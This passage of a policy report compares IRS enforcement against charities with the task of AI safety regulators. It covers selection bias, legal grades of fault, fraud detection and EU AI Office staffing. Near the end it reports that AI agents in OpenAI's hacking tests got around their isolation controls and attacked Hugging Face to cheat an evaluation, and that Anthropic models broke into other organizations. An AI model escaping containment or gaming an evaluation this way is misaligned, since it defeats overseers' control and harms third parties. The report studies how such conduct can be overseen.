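In 2017, TIGTA reviewed other search terms from 2004 to 2013 and found that staff had also singled out left-leaning groups, using words such as "Progressive" and "Occupy". This weakens the charge that the IRS was targeting conservatives in particular, but it doesn't show that the IRS treated both sides equally badly. It also suggests that the habit of sorting groups by name was older and more widespread than the 2013 report had indicated. The Justice Department had closed a criminal investigation in 2015 without bringing charges, after finding substantial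 mismanagement but no evidence of political motives that would support a prosecution. Investigators had the same difficulty with the IRS that a regulator has with a developer, because clumsy shortcuts by busy staff can look like bad faith.

By 2020, according to GAO, the IRS was referring complaints about political activity to a committee of three managers, drawn at random from a pool, who voted on whether each complaint deserved an examination. This takes more staff time than letting one classifier decide, but it prevents any single official from picking a political target, and nobody can choose which managers vote.

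The suspicion returned when the figures for fiscal 2025 came out. Examinations of the main Form 990 series rose by 33 percent, from 666 to 889. The law firm Fox Rothschild called the increase extraordinary and took it as a sign that the IRS was following through on the administration's announced objectives. The firm says the administration's statements had shifted from educational institutions to left-leaning organizations and those formed by political adversaries. *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS* (Young, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that the total amount of penalties in a category covering excise taxes and exempt organizations rose by 160 percent. Young is a Fox Rothschild partner who represents taxpayers in IRS disputes, so the two pieces are one opinion from someone whose practice benefits when charities worry about audits.

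IRS managers told TIGTA that the increase in examinations came from new hires, and most of the evidence supports this explanation over political targeting. The functions that oversee tax-exempt bonds and tribal governments also hired heavily and completed more examinations in 2025, and neither would be an obvious choice for targeting the president's opponents. The fiscal year began in October 2024, almost four months before the administration took office, and an examination begun on its instructions would have had to finish by the end of September 2025 to count. Revocations after an examination fell from 87 to 44 that year, whereas a crackdown would normally increase them, though revoking an exemption can take a long time. The number of penalties rose by only 4.5 percent, so a few very large ones could account for most of the increase in the amount.

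The rise also started from a low base. MinistryWatch, a news site that covers Christian charities, reports that examinations fell from 1,343 in 2022 to 666 in 2024. Fox Rothschild's percentages, multiplied together, imply that the 2025 figure was about a third of the 2016 figure.

Still, the total would be the same if the IRS had chosen 20 of the 889 organizations for political reasons, and taxpayer privacy law generally prevents the agency from answering an accusation by publishing a list of its cases. Hiring better explains the size of the increase, but somebody may still have influenced particular choices. Fiscal 2026 will be a better test, because the administration will have been in office for the whole year and the division will have fewer staff.

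### Choosing cases among AI developers

An AI regulator would find it even harder than the IRS did to build a useful risk score. A score has to be checked against known outcomes, and the IRS struggled to do this with thousands of examinations. A regulator that watches a few dozen developers might collect a few dozen outcomes a year. Many would be "no breach found", which covers both honest companies and those that hid a breach well. Software that flags unusual safety reports wouldn't need these outcomes, but the most unusual report could easily come from the company that was most candid about its model's dangers.

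The change rate would be just as misleading. Almost any developer's safety paperwork will contain a missed date or a slightly inaccurate description of a test. A new agency could therefore tell its legislature that 90 percent of its audits had led to corrections, even if it had never found a company that skipped an important test. It would do better to define serious findings in writing beforehand and report them separately, even in years when there are none.

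Complaints can reveal important problems that no form would show, but only if the person complaining was able to see them. For example, a donor may notice that a charity's director has bought a boat. Users of an AI system can report bad advice or a privacy leak, and an agency that relied on their complaints would spend its time on these visible harms. Only employees and a few contractors could report a skipped safety test, so whistleblower channels matter more than public complaints for enforcing AI safety rules.

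Small numbers also make it hard for an honest agency to prove that it chose fairly. Suppose a regulator oversees 30 developers, ten of which have publicly criticized the government, and it picks three for a full audit by lottery. At least two of the three will be critics about a quarter of the time. Newspapers will notice, because the companies will be famous and their politics well known. An agency that was punishing critics could produce the same result and call it chance. Three audits are too few to settle the argument with statistics, whereas someone who saw the IRS's thousands of case files could at least look for a pattern.

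The usual reply is to publish the selection criteria so that outsiders can compare the choices with the rules. The IRS does this partly through a yearly letter on its compliance priorities, most recently the *Tax Exempt and Government Entities Fiscal Year 2026 Program Letter*. The 2025 letter named tax-exempt hospitals and groups that pay college athletes for the use of their names. But the IRS keeps the details secret. GAO could not print the queries it had tested, because the IRS uses them to find noncompliance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 of the IRS's 126 uses of AI were either too sensitive to disclose or research projects exempt from disclosure.

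It is reasonable to keep selection criteria secret, because a charity that knows the dollar threshold in a query can report a figure just below it. Knowing the criteria can also improve compliance, as when an organization files a missing schedule to avoid attention. Disclosure does more harm with a deceptive AI developer, which could adjust how it reports test scores if it knew that the regulator audits companies whose scores jump between models.

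An agency can limit this drawback by publishing its priorities and procedures, keeping the exact thresholds private, and letting an independent auditor see everything. GAO's review worked much like this. Its staff read a sample of 114 queries, checked the program code and published what was wrong without revealing what the queries looked for. Such an audit protects better against sloppy or biased rules than against political interference, such as a phone call from a minister, that leaves no trace in the code.

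Random selection is the only method an agency can explain completely without helping anyone evade it. A developer that knows it has a one in ten chance of a deep audit can't use that knowledge to lower its chances. The results would also give the agency an unbiased sample for testing its other methods, which the Form 990 model lacked. But some scarce audits will go to companies that nobody had reason to suspect. With only a few dozen developers to oversee, a regulator might instead visit each one on a fixed schedule and randomly choose which of the company's safety claims to check in depth.

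## How regulators tell incompetence, negligence and deception apart

An examiner who finds a false figure in a return still has to work out how it got there. The treasurer may have misread the instructions, ignored them or made the figure up, and the figure would be the same in each case. US tax law treats these cases very differently and has had a long time to settle what the government must prove in each, so it is a good example of how much work that proof takes.

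### The grades of fault in tax law

A taxpayer who gets a return wrong despite a genuine effort can plead reasonable cause and good faith, and then generally owes only the missing tax and interest. Negligence, which the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* defines to include any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply, adds a penalty of 20 percent of the underpaid amount. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of fraud penalty* (2022) sets the penalty for fraud at 75 percent. Someone who underpaid by $100,000 could face a penalty of nothing, $20,000 or $75,000, depending on whether the cause was a good-faith mistake, negligence or fraud.

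The larger penalty, for fraud, requires much stronger evidence. The IRS's *Civil Fraud* (2021), a chapter of its examiners' manual, tells examiners to seek the penalty only with clear and convincing evidence, meaning that fraud is highly probable or reasonably certain. Examiners must show that the taxpayer intended to evade a tax he believed he owed. Carelessness, bad technical advice and sincere disagreement about the law do not prove such intent.

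A criminal conviction for tax evasion requires proof of willfulness beyond reasonable doubt. The leading case on the meaning of willfulness is that of John Cheek, an airline pilot who stopped filing returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances. He had attended seminars run by a group that thought the income tax was unconstitutional, and he testified that he sincerely believed wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defense, and it convicted him.

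In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Cheek's tax conviction. Willfulness in tax law means the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty", and a person who sincerely believes he has no such duty cannot knowingly violate it, however unreasonable the belief. The Court did not apply this reasoning to Cheek's belief that the tax was unconstitutional, because someone who argues that a law is invalid evidently knows what it requires.

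The ruling lets defendants plead ignorance, but jurors don't have to believe them. Judges in four civil cases had already told Cheek that many of his arguments were frivolous or long rejected, and there was evidence that a lawyer had warned him too. A second jury convicted him. An AI regulator could create this sort of evidence with little effort. If it wrote to every developer explaining why a certain test design is inadequate, a developer that kept using the design would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

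The legal grades match the three kinds of developer only roughly. Incompetence and negligence are especially hard to separate, since a firm that lacks a skill and makes no reasonable effort to acquire it is both incompetent and negligent. Tax law partly avoids the problem by also applying the 20 percent penalty to any "substantial understatement", which for most individuals means one that exceeds both $5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. The IRS can then base the penalty on the size of the error and leave the taxpayer to argue that he was careful.

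### What a charity's managers knew

These penalties are percentages of the tax owed, so they have little effect on a charity that owes none. The IRS can revoke the charity's exemption, but that may hurt the people the charity serves more than the insider who took the money. In 1996 Congress added section 4958 to the tax code to tax the people involved instead. The IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* explains how the section works.

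Suppose a charity pays its founder $300,000 for work worth $200,000. The founder owes a tax of 25 percent of the extra $100,000, and another $200,000 if he does not correct the overpayment in time. The IRS does not have to prove that he knew the pay was excessive, though it can cancel the 25 percent tax in some circumstances. Board members who approved the pay together owe 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction, but only if they acted willfully and without reasonable cause, and the IRS proves they knew the pay was excessive.

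A director has knowledge under this rule only if he knew the facts that made the pay excessive, was aware that it might break the rule, and either knew that it did or negligently failed to find out. The test therefore covers a director who suspected a violation but avoided checking, but not one who never wondered. A director is usually safe if he gave a lawyer or valuer all the facts and relied on a reasoned written opinion, even if the opinion turns out to be wrong.

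AI developers would presumably like similar protection for hiring an outside evaluator, and the idea has some merit because it would reward them for seeking outside advice. But the tax rule requires full disclosure to the adviser, and opinions that just recite the facts and state a conclusion don't qualify. An AI regulator would have to know what the developer showed the evaluator, or the protection would mostly benefit developers that were selective about what they shared.

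### Badges of fraud

People who lie on a tax return seldom record their intent, so the IRS usually has to infer it from their actions. The IRS's *Recognizing and Developing Fraud* (2023) lists dozens of signs, known as indicators or badges of fraud, including keeping two sets of books, backdating documents, lying to the examiner and destroying records just after an examination starts. Some apply particularly to charities, such as false receipts for donors and false statements in an application for exempt status.

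Some badges are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to keep a second set of books. But the list also includes inadequate records and returns that don't match the ledger, and any badly run charity will have both. The manual notes that most fraud cases involve taxpayers with poor internal controls or none, so the organizations most prone to honest mistakes are also the easiest places to cheat. A badge is therefore only a reason to investigate further. To prove fraud, the examiner needs what the manual calls an affirmative act, something the taxpayer did to deceive.

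Evidence of deception at an AI company might be a set of test results that differs from the published one, or logs that someone deleted after the regulator asked about them. It would show up only in internal records and messages.

Following up a badge of fraud takes a lot of staff time. The IRS examiner first documents it and persuades a manager to pursue it. The examiner then consults a fraud advisor, through an in-house expert if the case involves an exempt organization, and draws up a plan. Next, the examiner follows every lead, copies the relevant documents, records where each one came from and tries to get the taxpayer's explanation for each discrepancy. The advisor checks on progress at least every 60 days. If the examiner establishes an affirmative act of fraud, the examination stops while the IRS considers a criminal referral. If no criminal case follows, the examiner may still have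 to write up the evidence of intent for the civil penalty, and must fully explain in the file any decision not to seek it.

For a negligence penalty, the examiner mainly needs the return, the books and a view of what reasonable effort would have looked like. A busy examiner therefore has a good reason to call a suspicious error careless, collect a 20 percent penalty and close the case. The IRS seems to be aware of this, because it leaves cases under fraud development out of the monthly reports that show managers how long cases are taking. This spares examiners some questions about delays, but it doesn't reduce the work of developing a fraud case.

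Many examiners also lack fraud training. Managers in the exempt-organizations division told TIGTA that their examiners do narrowly focused reviews and should refer possible fraud to a unit of specially trained agents. This saves money on training, but it relies on an examiner who is checking something like a payroll form to notice the fraud.

### What the IRS stopped examining

GAO's *Tax-Law Enforcement* (2019) counts how often the IRS examined abusive tax schemes, many of which use charities. In one such scheme, the syndicated conservation easement, a promoter buys land, gets an appraisal that greatly exaggerates what a builder would pay for it, and sells shares to investors. The investors give a charity the right to prevent building on the land, then deduct more than they paid for their shares. The charity may have done nothing wrong. To challenge the deduction, the IRS has to dispute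 the appraisal, and different IRS divisions oversee the charity and the investors.

The division that oversees exempt organizations examined 886 returns involving abusive transactions in fiscal 2009 and ten or fewer in 2017, a fall of at least 98.9 percent. But 2009 was an unusual peak, and measured from 2008 the fall is about 90 percent. GAO's yearly figures also raise doubts about how much of it staff shortages can explain:

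| Fiscal year | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations of abusive transactions | 103 | 886 | 332 | 34 | 26 |
| All exempt-organization examinations | 7,861 | 10,187 | 11,699 | 10,575 | 6,392 |
| Abusive transactions as a share | 1.3% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Examinations of abusive transactions fell by 96 percent between 2009 and 2013, while the total number of examinations rose slightly. GAO links the decline to shrinking resources, but it looks more like the end of a big project. Shrinking resources better explain why examinations of abusive transactions never recovered after 2013, when the total fell too.

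Data from the IRS's business divisions are stronger evidence that enforcement drops most in hard cases. Their examinations of schemes likely to involve an exempt entity fell 92 percent, from 1,176 in 2008 to 99 in 2017. Over the same years, IRS examinations of individual tax returns fell by only a third, and those of corporate returns by slightly more.

Poor results can't explain the cut. Those scheme examinations led the IRS to recommend $8.3 billion in tax changes over the decade, or about $9,000 for each hour of staff time. Nearly all of it came from large businesses, and the final bills may have been lower. But each examination took 218 hours on average, compared with 42 for abusive transactions in general. A manager who has to report how many cases were closed can close five ordinary ones in the time one of these takes.

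Exempt organizations must also report themselves when they take part in certain prohibited shelters. Only 33 did so between 2004 and 2016. Other taxpayers named an exempt entity in 32,847 of their own disclosures between 2000 and 2017. Those disclosures cover a much wider range of transactions, many of them legal, so the gap doesn't measure how many exempt organizations broke the rule. But it suggests that an agency looking for deception should ask the other parties to a transaction.

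### The Key Worldwide Foundation

The Key Worldwide Foundation, the sham charity in the US college admissions scandal, shows that a regulator may be unable to learn much from a deceiver's paperwork. The admissions consultant Rick Singer ran it, and the IRS approved it in about 2013. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. William Rick Singer* (2019), he charged $15,000 to $75,000 a test to have someone else take a child's entrance exam or correct the answers, and he bribed coaches to recruit children for sports that some of them did not play.

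Parents paid much of this money to the foundation as donations. Its staff sent them letters stating that the parents had received nothing in return, which let them deduct the bribes from their taxable income. The IRS lists false receipts among its badges of fraud, but the parents had no reason to complain about these. Singer pleaded guilty in 2019.

On paper, the foundation was a fast-growing education charity whose yearly revenue rose from $451,600 in 2013 to $3.7 million in 2016, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *College Admissions Scandal Highlights an Overwhelmed IRS, Nonprofit Experts Say* (2019). It disclosed many of its payments to universities. The Los Angeles Times' *Rick Singer's nonprofit was supposed to help poor kids* (2019) found $252,500 for University of Texas athletics in the 2016 return, and $18,550 for a group helping Cambodians. Marcus Owens, who once ran the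 IRS's exempt-organizations division, says in Bloomberg's *College Scandal Involved Shadowy Charity With 'Yellow Flags'* that nothing in the filings would have automatically triggered an examination. The foundation had avoided describing what it really did and lied about some of its grants.

An experienced person reading the foundation's paperwork, however, might well have become suspicious. Bloomberg points out that the foundation took in more than $7 million over four years without listing any employees. Two of its three officers reported working zero hours. It gave $33,329 to an entity at its own address and paid a Georgetown tennis coach almost $1.5 million as a consultant.

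Unpaid officers and a founder who runs everything are easier to recognize as warning signs in hindsight. Many honest charities probably have both, and a dishonest charity can file a return with nothing odd in it. Tax Notes' *TIGTA Finds Weaknesses in Exempt Org Examination Procedures* reports the inspector general's warning that information on exempt organizations' returns "does not always indicate noncompliance".

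Phone calls would have helped more than further reading. When Bloomberg's reporters contacted the six groups named as partners on the foundation's website, three said they had never heard of it or had no partnership with it. Some supposed grant recipients said they had never received any money. An IRS examiner could have made the same calls in an afternoon if the agency had selected the case for examination.

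### Why checks for errors miss lies

Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British detective, explains in *License to Steal*, his book on health insurance fraud, why checks that catch honest mistakes can miss deception. Insurers' software checks whether a claim has the right codes, an eligible patient and a plausible treatment at a normal price. This works well on honest doctors who make billing mistakes. But a crook who learns what a correct claim looks like can bill for treatment that never took place, and the software will approve payment, often without anyone seeing the claim. Sparrow also warns that asking for medical records may not help, because someone who invented a treatment can invent the record too, so the insurer has to ask the patient whether the treatment took place.

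A similar check on AI developers could leave the regulator with worse odds than a lottery. Suppose it reviews the safety documents of 30 developers and flags the ones that look deficient. All the numbers here are invented:

| Kind of developer | Number | Chance of a flag | Average number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Incompetent | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| Negligent | 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
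| Deceptive | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Total | 30 | | 10.5 |

Deceptive developers make up 10 percent of the whole group, under 6 percent of those flagged, and about 12 percent of those that pass. A developer that passes the review is therefore slightly more likely to be deceptive than one picked at random from the group. If each developer's chance of being flagged is independent of the others', the review will miss all three deceptive developers about half the time.

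The review would still be worth doing, because it finds 8.4 of the 12 incompetent and negligent developers on average, compared with about 4.2 if the same number of companies were chosen at random. But treating the flagged companies as the suspects and the rest as cleared would be a mistake. A regulator that sent its few skilled investigators only to flagged companies would usually have them looking for deception at the wrong companies.

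The result depends on the assumption that deceivers prepare good paperwork. If the review flagged 70 percent of deceivers, the same rate as for careless firms, they would make up 17.5 percent of the flagged group, and a flag would be a useful clue. The review beats a random draw at finding deceivers if it flags more than about 37 percent of them, though most flagged companies would still be honest.

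It is hard to know whether real deceivers fall above or below 37 percent. Singer's returns had some odd features, and the man with 76 charities at one mailbox was not trying to be subtle. But both were caught, and better liars may still be filing. An AI company can afford good lawyers and can use a language model to check a thousand pages for contradictions overnight. But it also has to keep its story consistent with later incident reports and with what outside researchers find when they test its model, which should get harder over the years. The assumption is probably right for a first review of documents and weaker for a company with a long public record.

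A deceiver can fake evidence of good management too. In 2025 the founder of a New York charity admitted to a fraud that included lying about its oversight and governance, according to the IRS's *Founder and former CEO of charity pleads guilty to multimillion-dollar charity fraud*. AI safety frameworks also describe internal committees and controls, and a regulator shouldn't rely much on the description alone.

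### Fault in the AI statutes

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The ban applies to all frontier developers, whereas some of the law's other duties apply only to large ones, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). It exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators added this exemption late, in the same amendments that cut the maximum penalty.

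SB 53's exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. This makes it much narrower than the defense in Cheek's case, where a sincere belief was enough even if it was absurd. A developer that sincerely makes an unreasonable statement has still broken the law, so California does not need to prove that the developer lied.

Of the three companies whose reports about biological weapons were wrong, the one that hid its real result clearly breaks SB 53. So does the one whose managers cut the test short, even if they believed what they published, because it was not reasonable to rely on half a test. The third company acted in good faith, because its evaluators didn't realize they had designed a bad test. Its case would depend on whether competent evaluators would have known better. They may well disagree about that in such a young field, so the company would have a decent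 argument.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader test in the RAISE Act. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the act as requiring companies to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. This negligence standard covered a company's conduct as well as its statements, so a regulator could have used it against a developer that honestly published a reckless plan. The amended act follows California's law closely and leaves out the ban on unreasonable risk, so a New York case is now more likely to be about whether the developer published, reported and followed its own framework.

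The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that "intentionally or negligently" break their duties, including by supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. As in California, the regulator can win without proving that the company lied. But the EU rule has an advantage for investigators because it covers answers to specific questions. It is much harder for a company to be vague about when a test ended and who saw the results than to write a vague safety framework that is hard to call false.

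None of these laws increases the penalty for deceit by nearly as much as the jump from 20 to 75 percent. A regulator that can get much the same fine for carelessness has little reason to spend months proving deceit, and it will probably settle for carelessness. That saves staff time, but the agency then never learns whether the company lied. A company that cut one test short may be reliable about everything else, but if it faked a result, the agency can't trust any of its other reports.

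The best evidence of intent will often come from employees, and the IRS's list of badges of fraud includes their testimony about irregular practices. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations, and according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, large developers must let them report dangers anonymously inside the company. Unfortunately, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although they may have run the tests.

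### Strict liability

A legislature could make developers strictly liable, so that a false report or a missing test is a violation whatever the reason. The regulator would need to prove only what happened. A small agency could bring more cases, and faster, because it would not have to read years of emails to find out what executives believed. Strict liability also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. Under a rule that punishes only knowing violations, an executive who suspects that a test went badly is better off not asking about it.

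Tax law already imposes some liability regardless of what a person knew or intended. The founder in the section 4958 example owes the 25 percent tax whether or not he knew he was overpaid, while the directors owe theirs only if they knew. A taxpayer who underpays through a transaction with no real economic purpose beyond avoiding tax can't escape the penalty by pleading reasonable cause. SB 53 also has some strict duties. It makes a large developer liable for failing to publish or follow its framework, and it doesn't mention intent.

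But strict liability helps only after the regulator has found the violation. If a company reports a bad test result as a good one, someone still has to discover the real result. Suppose the regulator in the example of the 30 developers follows up each flag, clears the compliant companies and fines the rest. It would issue nine fines on average. Incompetent companies would be fined because they are easy to catch, but fewer than one fine would go to a deceptive company.

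The more common objection is that strict liability treats honest and dishonest firms alike. Some of this is tolerable, because a fine for an honest mistake still gives a company a reason to be careful. The worse effect is that it discourages candor, since a developer that finds a flaw in its own published test can either admit it and pay a fine or keep quiet and probably pay nothing. Charities face a similar choice with their donors. Webber (2026), in *Nonprofit fraud isn't surging. Enforcement is*, cites a 2023 study that found donations fell after charities reported fraud, although donors were less likely to cut their giving if the charity was open about it, recovered the money and took steps to prevent a repeat.

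A regulator can partly distinguish incompetence, negligence and deception by checking who found the problem first, without investigating anyone's state of mind. When the IRS decides whether a charity that overpaid an insider should keep its tax exemption, it gives more weight to safeguards and repayment if the charity found the overpayment and acted before the IRS found it. Repayment after the IRS finds out is never enough by itself. The order of events is much easier to establish than a motive, and coming forward early should be much easier for an honest company than for a deceptive one. A deceptive company could still report a few small errors to build trust, so early disclosure should reduce the penalty only for the disclosed error and should not reduce scrutiny of the company elsewhere.

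## Who enforces AI safety rules, and with what staff and money

An investigator trying to prove what a developer knew needs a legal right to see the company's records and enough expertise to understand them. In late 2026 few regulators had both. The EU AI Office had strong legal powers but a small technical staff. The UK's AI Security Institute had a much larger technical staff but no power to compel anyone. The California office that receives incident reports under the state's law on frontier developers had very little power to follow them up.

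### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the rules had applied for a year by then, but the office could not enforce them and spent the time helping companies comply. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. This extra time probably matters little for safety, because developers replace their most capable models so often.

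The office's powers come in three steps, according to Lawfare. It can begin by demanding documents and information. *Article 91*, the European Commission's guide to that part of the Act, says the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and what the developer must supply. If the answers are inadequate, or a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts to do this, and the developer must give them access, which can include source code. If the office then finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix it. In an extreme case, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

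The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate. It also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

These powers cover much of what an investigator of deception would need. But Lawfare's examples of what the office can demand are technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other compliance materials, and a company writes most of these knowing that a regulator may read them. Asking for the messages in which managers discussed a bad test result would be a much bolder use of the power.

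Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. By Gunningham's test, this should suit the office because it will deal with the same firms often. The main risk is that a deceptive developer would learn from these dialogues what the office suspects.

A case can also end in a settlement, in which the developer offers commitments that deal with a serious risk and the Commission makes them legally binding. A settlement saves staff time and may fix the problem quickly, but the office may never find out whether the company lied.

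The office also triages companies by whether they have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Signatories get "increased trust" from the Commission, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Lawfare names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. This rule is easy to apply and encourages companies to sign, but signing is a poor guide to honesty because deceptive developers also have a strong incentive to sign.

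### How many people enforce the Act

Many of the AI Office's staff don't work on enforcement. Before the office's powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in a written answer that it had more than 140 staff. These included over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, lists six units, four of which have names that don't suggest enforcement, such as "AI for societal good" and "Excellence in AI and robotics". According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the office also represents the Commission in international forums and coordinates work on technical standards.

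Two units do most of the enforcement, one for compliance and one for the safety of the most advanced models. Together they had 71 people at the end of July 2026, about half the office's staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the safety unit than Virkkunen did, which may reflect departures or different counting methods.

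| Date | Part of the AI Office | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2026 | Whole office | More than 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | Safety unit | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 28, 2026 | Unit that evaluates models | 36 | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | Safety and compliance units | 71 | Politis |
| During 2027 (expected) | New posts in those two units | About 40 | Politis |

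ABC News reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. They will probably fill the 40 or so posts that Politis expects to become available in 2027. If so, the office began enforcing the Act well before most of them could start.

Adding 40 people to the AI Office's 71 would increase its staff by 56 percent. The IRS's Exempt Organizations function completed fewer examinations after growing by about as much. The AI Office would grow in less time, during its first full year of enforcement.

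Outside estimates of what the office needs are higher still. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 people. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With all the planned posts filled, the two units would have about 111 people, which is 56 percent of Voss's figure and 69 percent of Pour Demain's. Pour Demain campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, so it has a stake in the estimate. Nobody has run a regulator like this before, so any estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

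The two units have 71 people, or roughly two for each of the more than 30 AI companies to which the Commission has sent questions about copyright. That is generous by the standards of charity oversight, but the comparison makes the AI Office look better staffed than it is. The largest developers are far more complicated than a typical charity and can assign more lawyers to a single request than the office has people to read the reply.

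### The extra work from the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office's job grew just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to July 8, 2026, amended the AI Act to simplify it. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also made the AI Office responsible for systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines.

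The office therefore supervises developers' models and the chatbots they run on them. It must ensure that these chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine, and that AI-generated images carry markings that software can read. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent applies from December 2, 2026.

These rules are reasonable, but enforcing them will compete with safety testing for the same staff. Anyone with a phone can check whether a chatbot identifies itself, and the victim of a fake sexual image has a strong reason to complain. The office has opened a channel for complaints from citizens and businesses, according to Politis. It has another for whistleblowers at AI companies, which will probably get far fewer messages. The office will face pressure to deal first with breaches the public can see.

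### Hiring in Brussels and London

Limited funding only partly explains the AI Office's staff shortage. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office's rules on pay and nationality also hindered hiring. Its recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with little tax. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, which is more than eight times the top advertised salary.

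Staff must also be citizens of an EU country, and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities. Many European experts have already moved to the United States or London, and others don't want to live in Brussels. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept another job while they wait. Even so, the office recruited people from Google, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

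Senior posts took longest to fill. In autumn 2025 the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. By the end of July 2026, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, was the lead scientific adviser. The office can also call on the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts should help with evaluations, but its own staff still have to choose the questions and judge the results.

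Virkkunen told Parliament that the safety unit's technical staff were particularly strong in cybersecurity. That expertise suited the most serious known incidents of 2026, which were computer break-ins. It would help less in judging whether a developer's test for biological weapons risks was badly designed or deliberately cut short.

The UK's AI Security Institute hired much faster than the EU's AI Office. By August 2025 it had around 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, and at least two people had left the AI Office that year to join it. The institute began with £100 million (about $135 million), while the AI Office began with €46.5 million (about $55 million). It could pay more than usual civil service rates, and it hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the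 usual bureaucracy.

But without enforcement powers, the institute needs a developer's consent to test a model, and it can't demand access to versions, records or people that the developer wants to withhold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also began by testing models under voluntary agreements in 2025. Such agreements work well with companies that want to find problems. They also give staff practice, which the AI Office will need before it can use compulsory access well. A deceptive developer, however, could decline, or agree only to tests it expects to pass.

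The AI Office was in a similar position until August 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on Anthropic's offer of access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Virkkunen said that providing information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory once the office had its full powers.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The office gained its powers just after two disclosures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when roughly 1,200 AI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that the aim was to cheat on the evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organizations during tests.

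The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the office. He describes its approach until then as very cooperative. Three weeks is quick for a new regulator. The Commission took a few months to open its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and issued no fines in the first year. According to Lawfare, the Commission had more staff for that law and years of experience with competition cases.

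Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect the models from theft by people or by an AI. The office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company does not reply, the office can send a second request and then fine it.

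The question about outside evaluators is particularly good because the office can compare the answer with what the evaluators say. A developer's account of its own monitoring would be harder to check without going inside the company.

The requests on copyright went to more than 30 companies, all developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. An official can check whether a summary is missing in a few minutes, so it is sensible to clear up such cases early. But if most of the requests concern missing summaries, counting them will make the office look busier on safety than it is.

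Virkkunen would not name the companies that received the security questions. She said the office had left out some advanced developers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months. Leaving them out may be a good use of limited time, but outsiders can't tell how open those companies were in their conversations with the office.

The Commission then toughened its language. Virkkunen wrote that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On September 11 a spokesman told journalists, "The AI Act is fully enforced", and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

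A recall would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release. The Commission can take a product off the European market, but the company would still have the model on its own computers.

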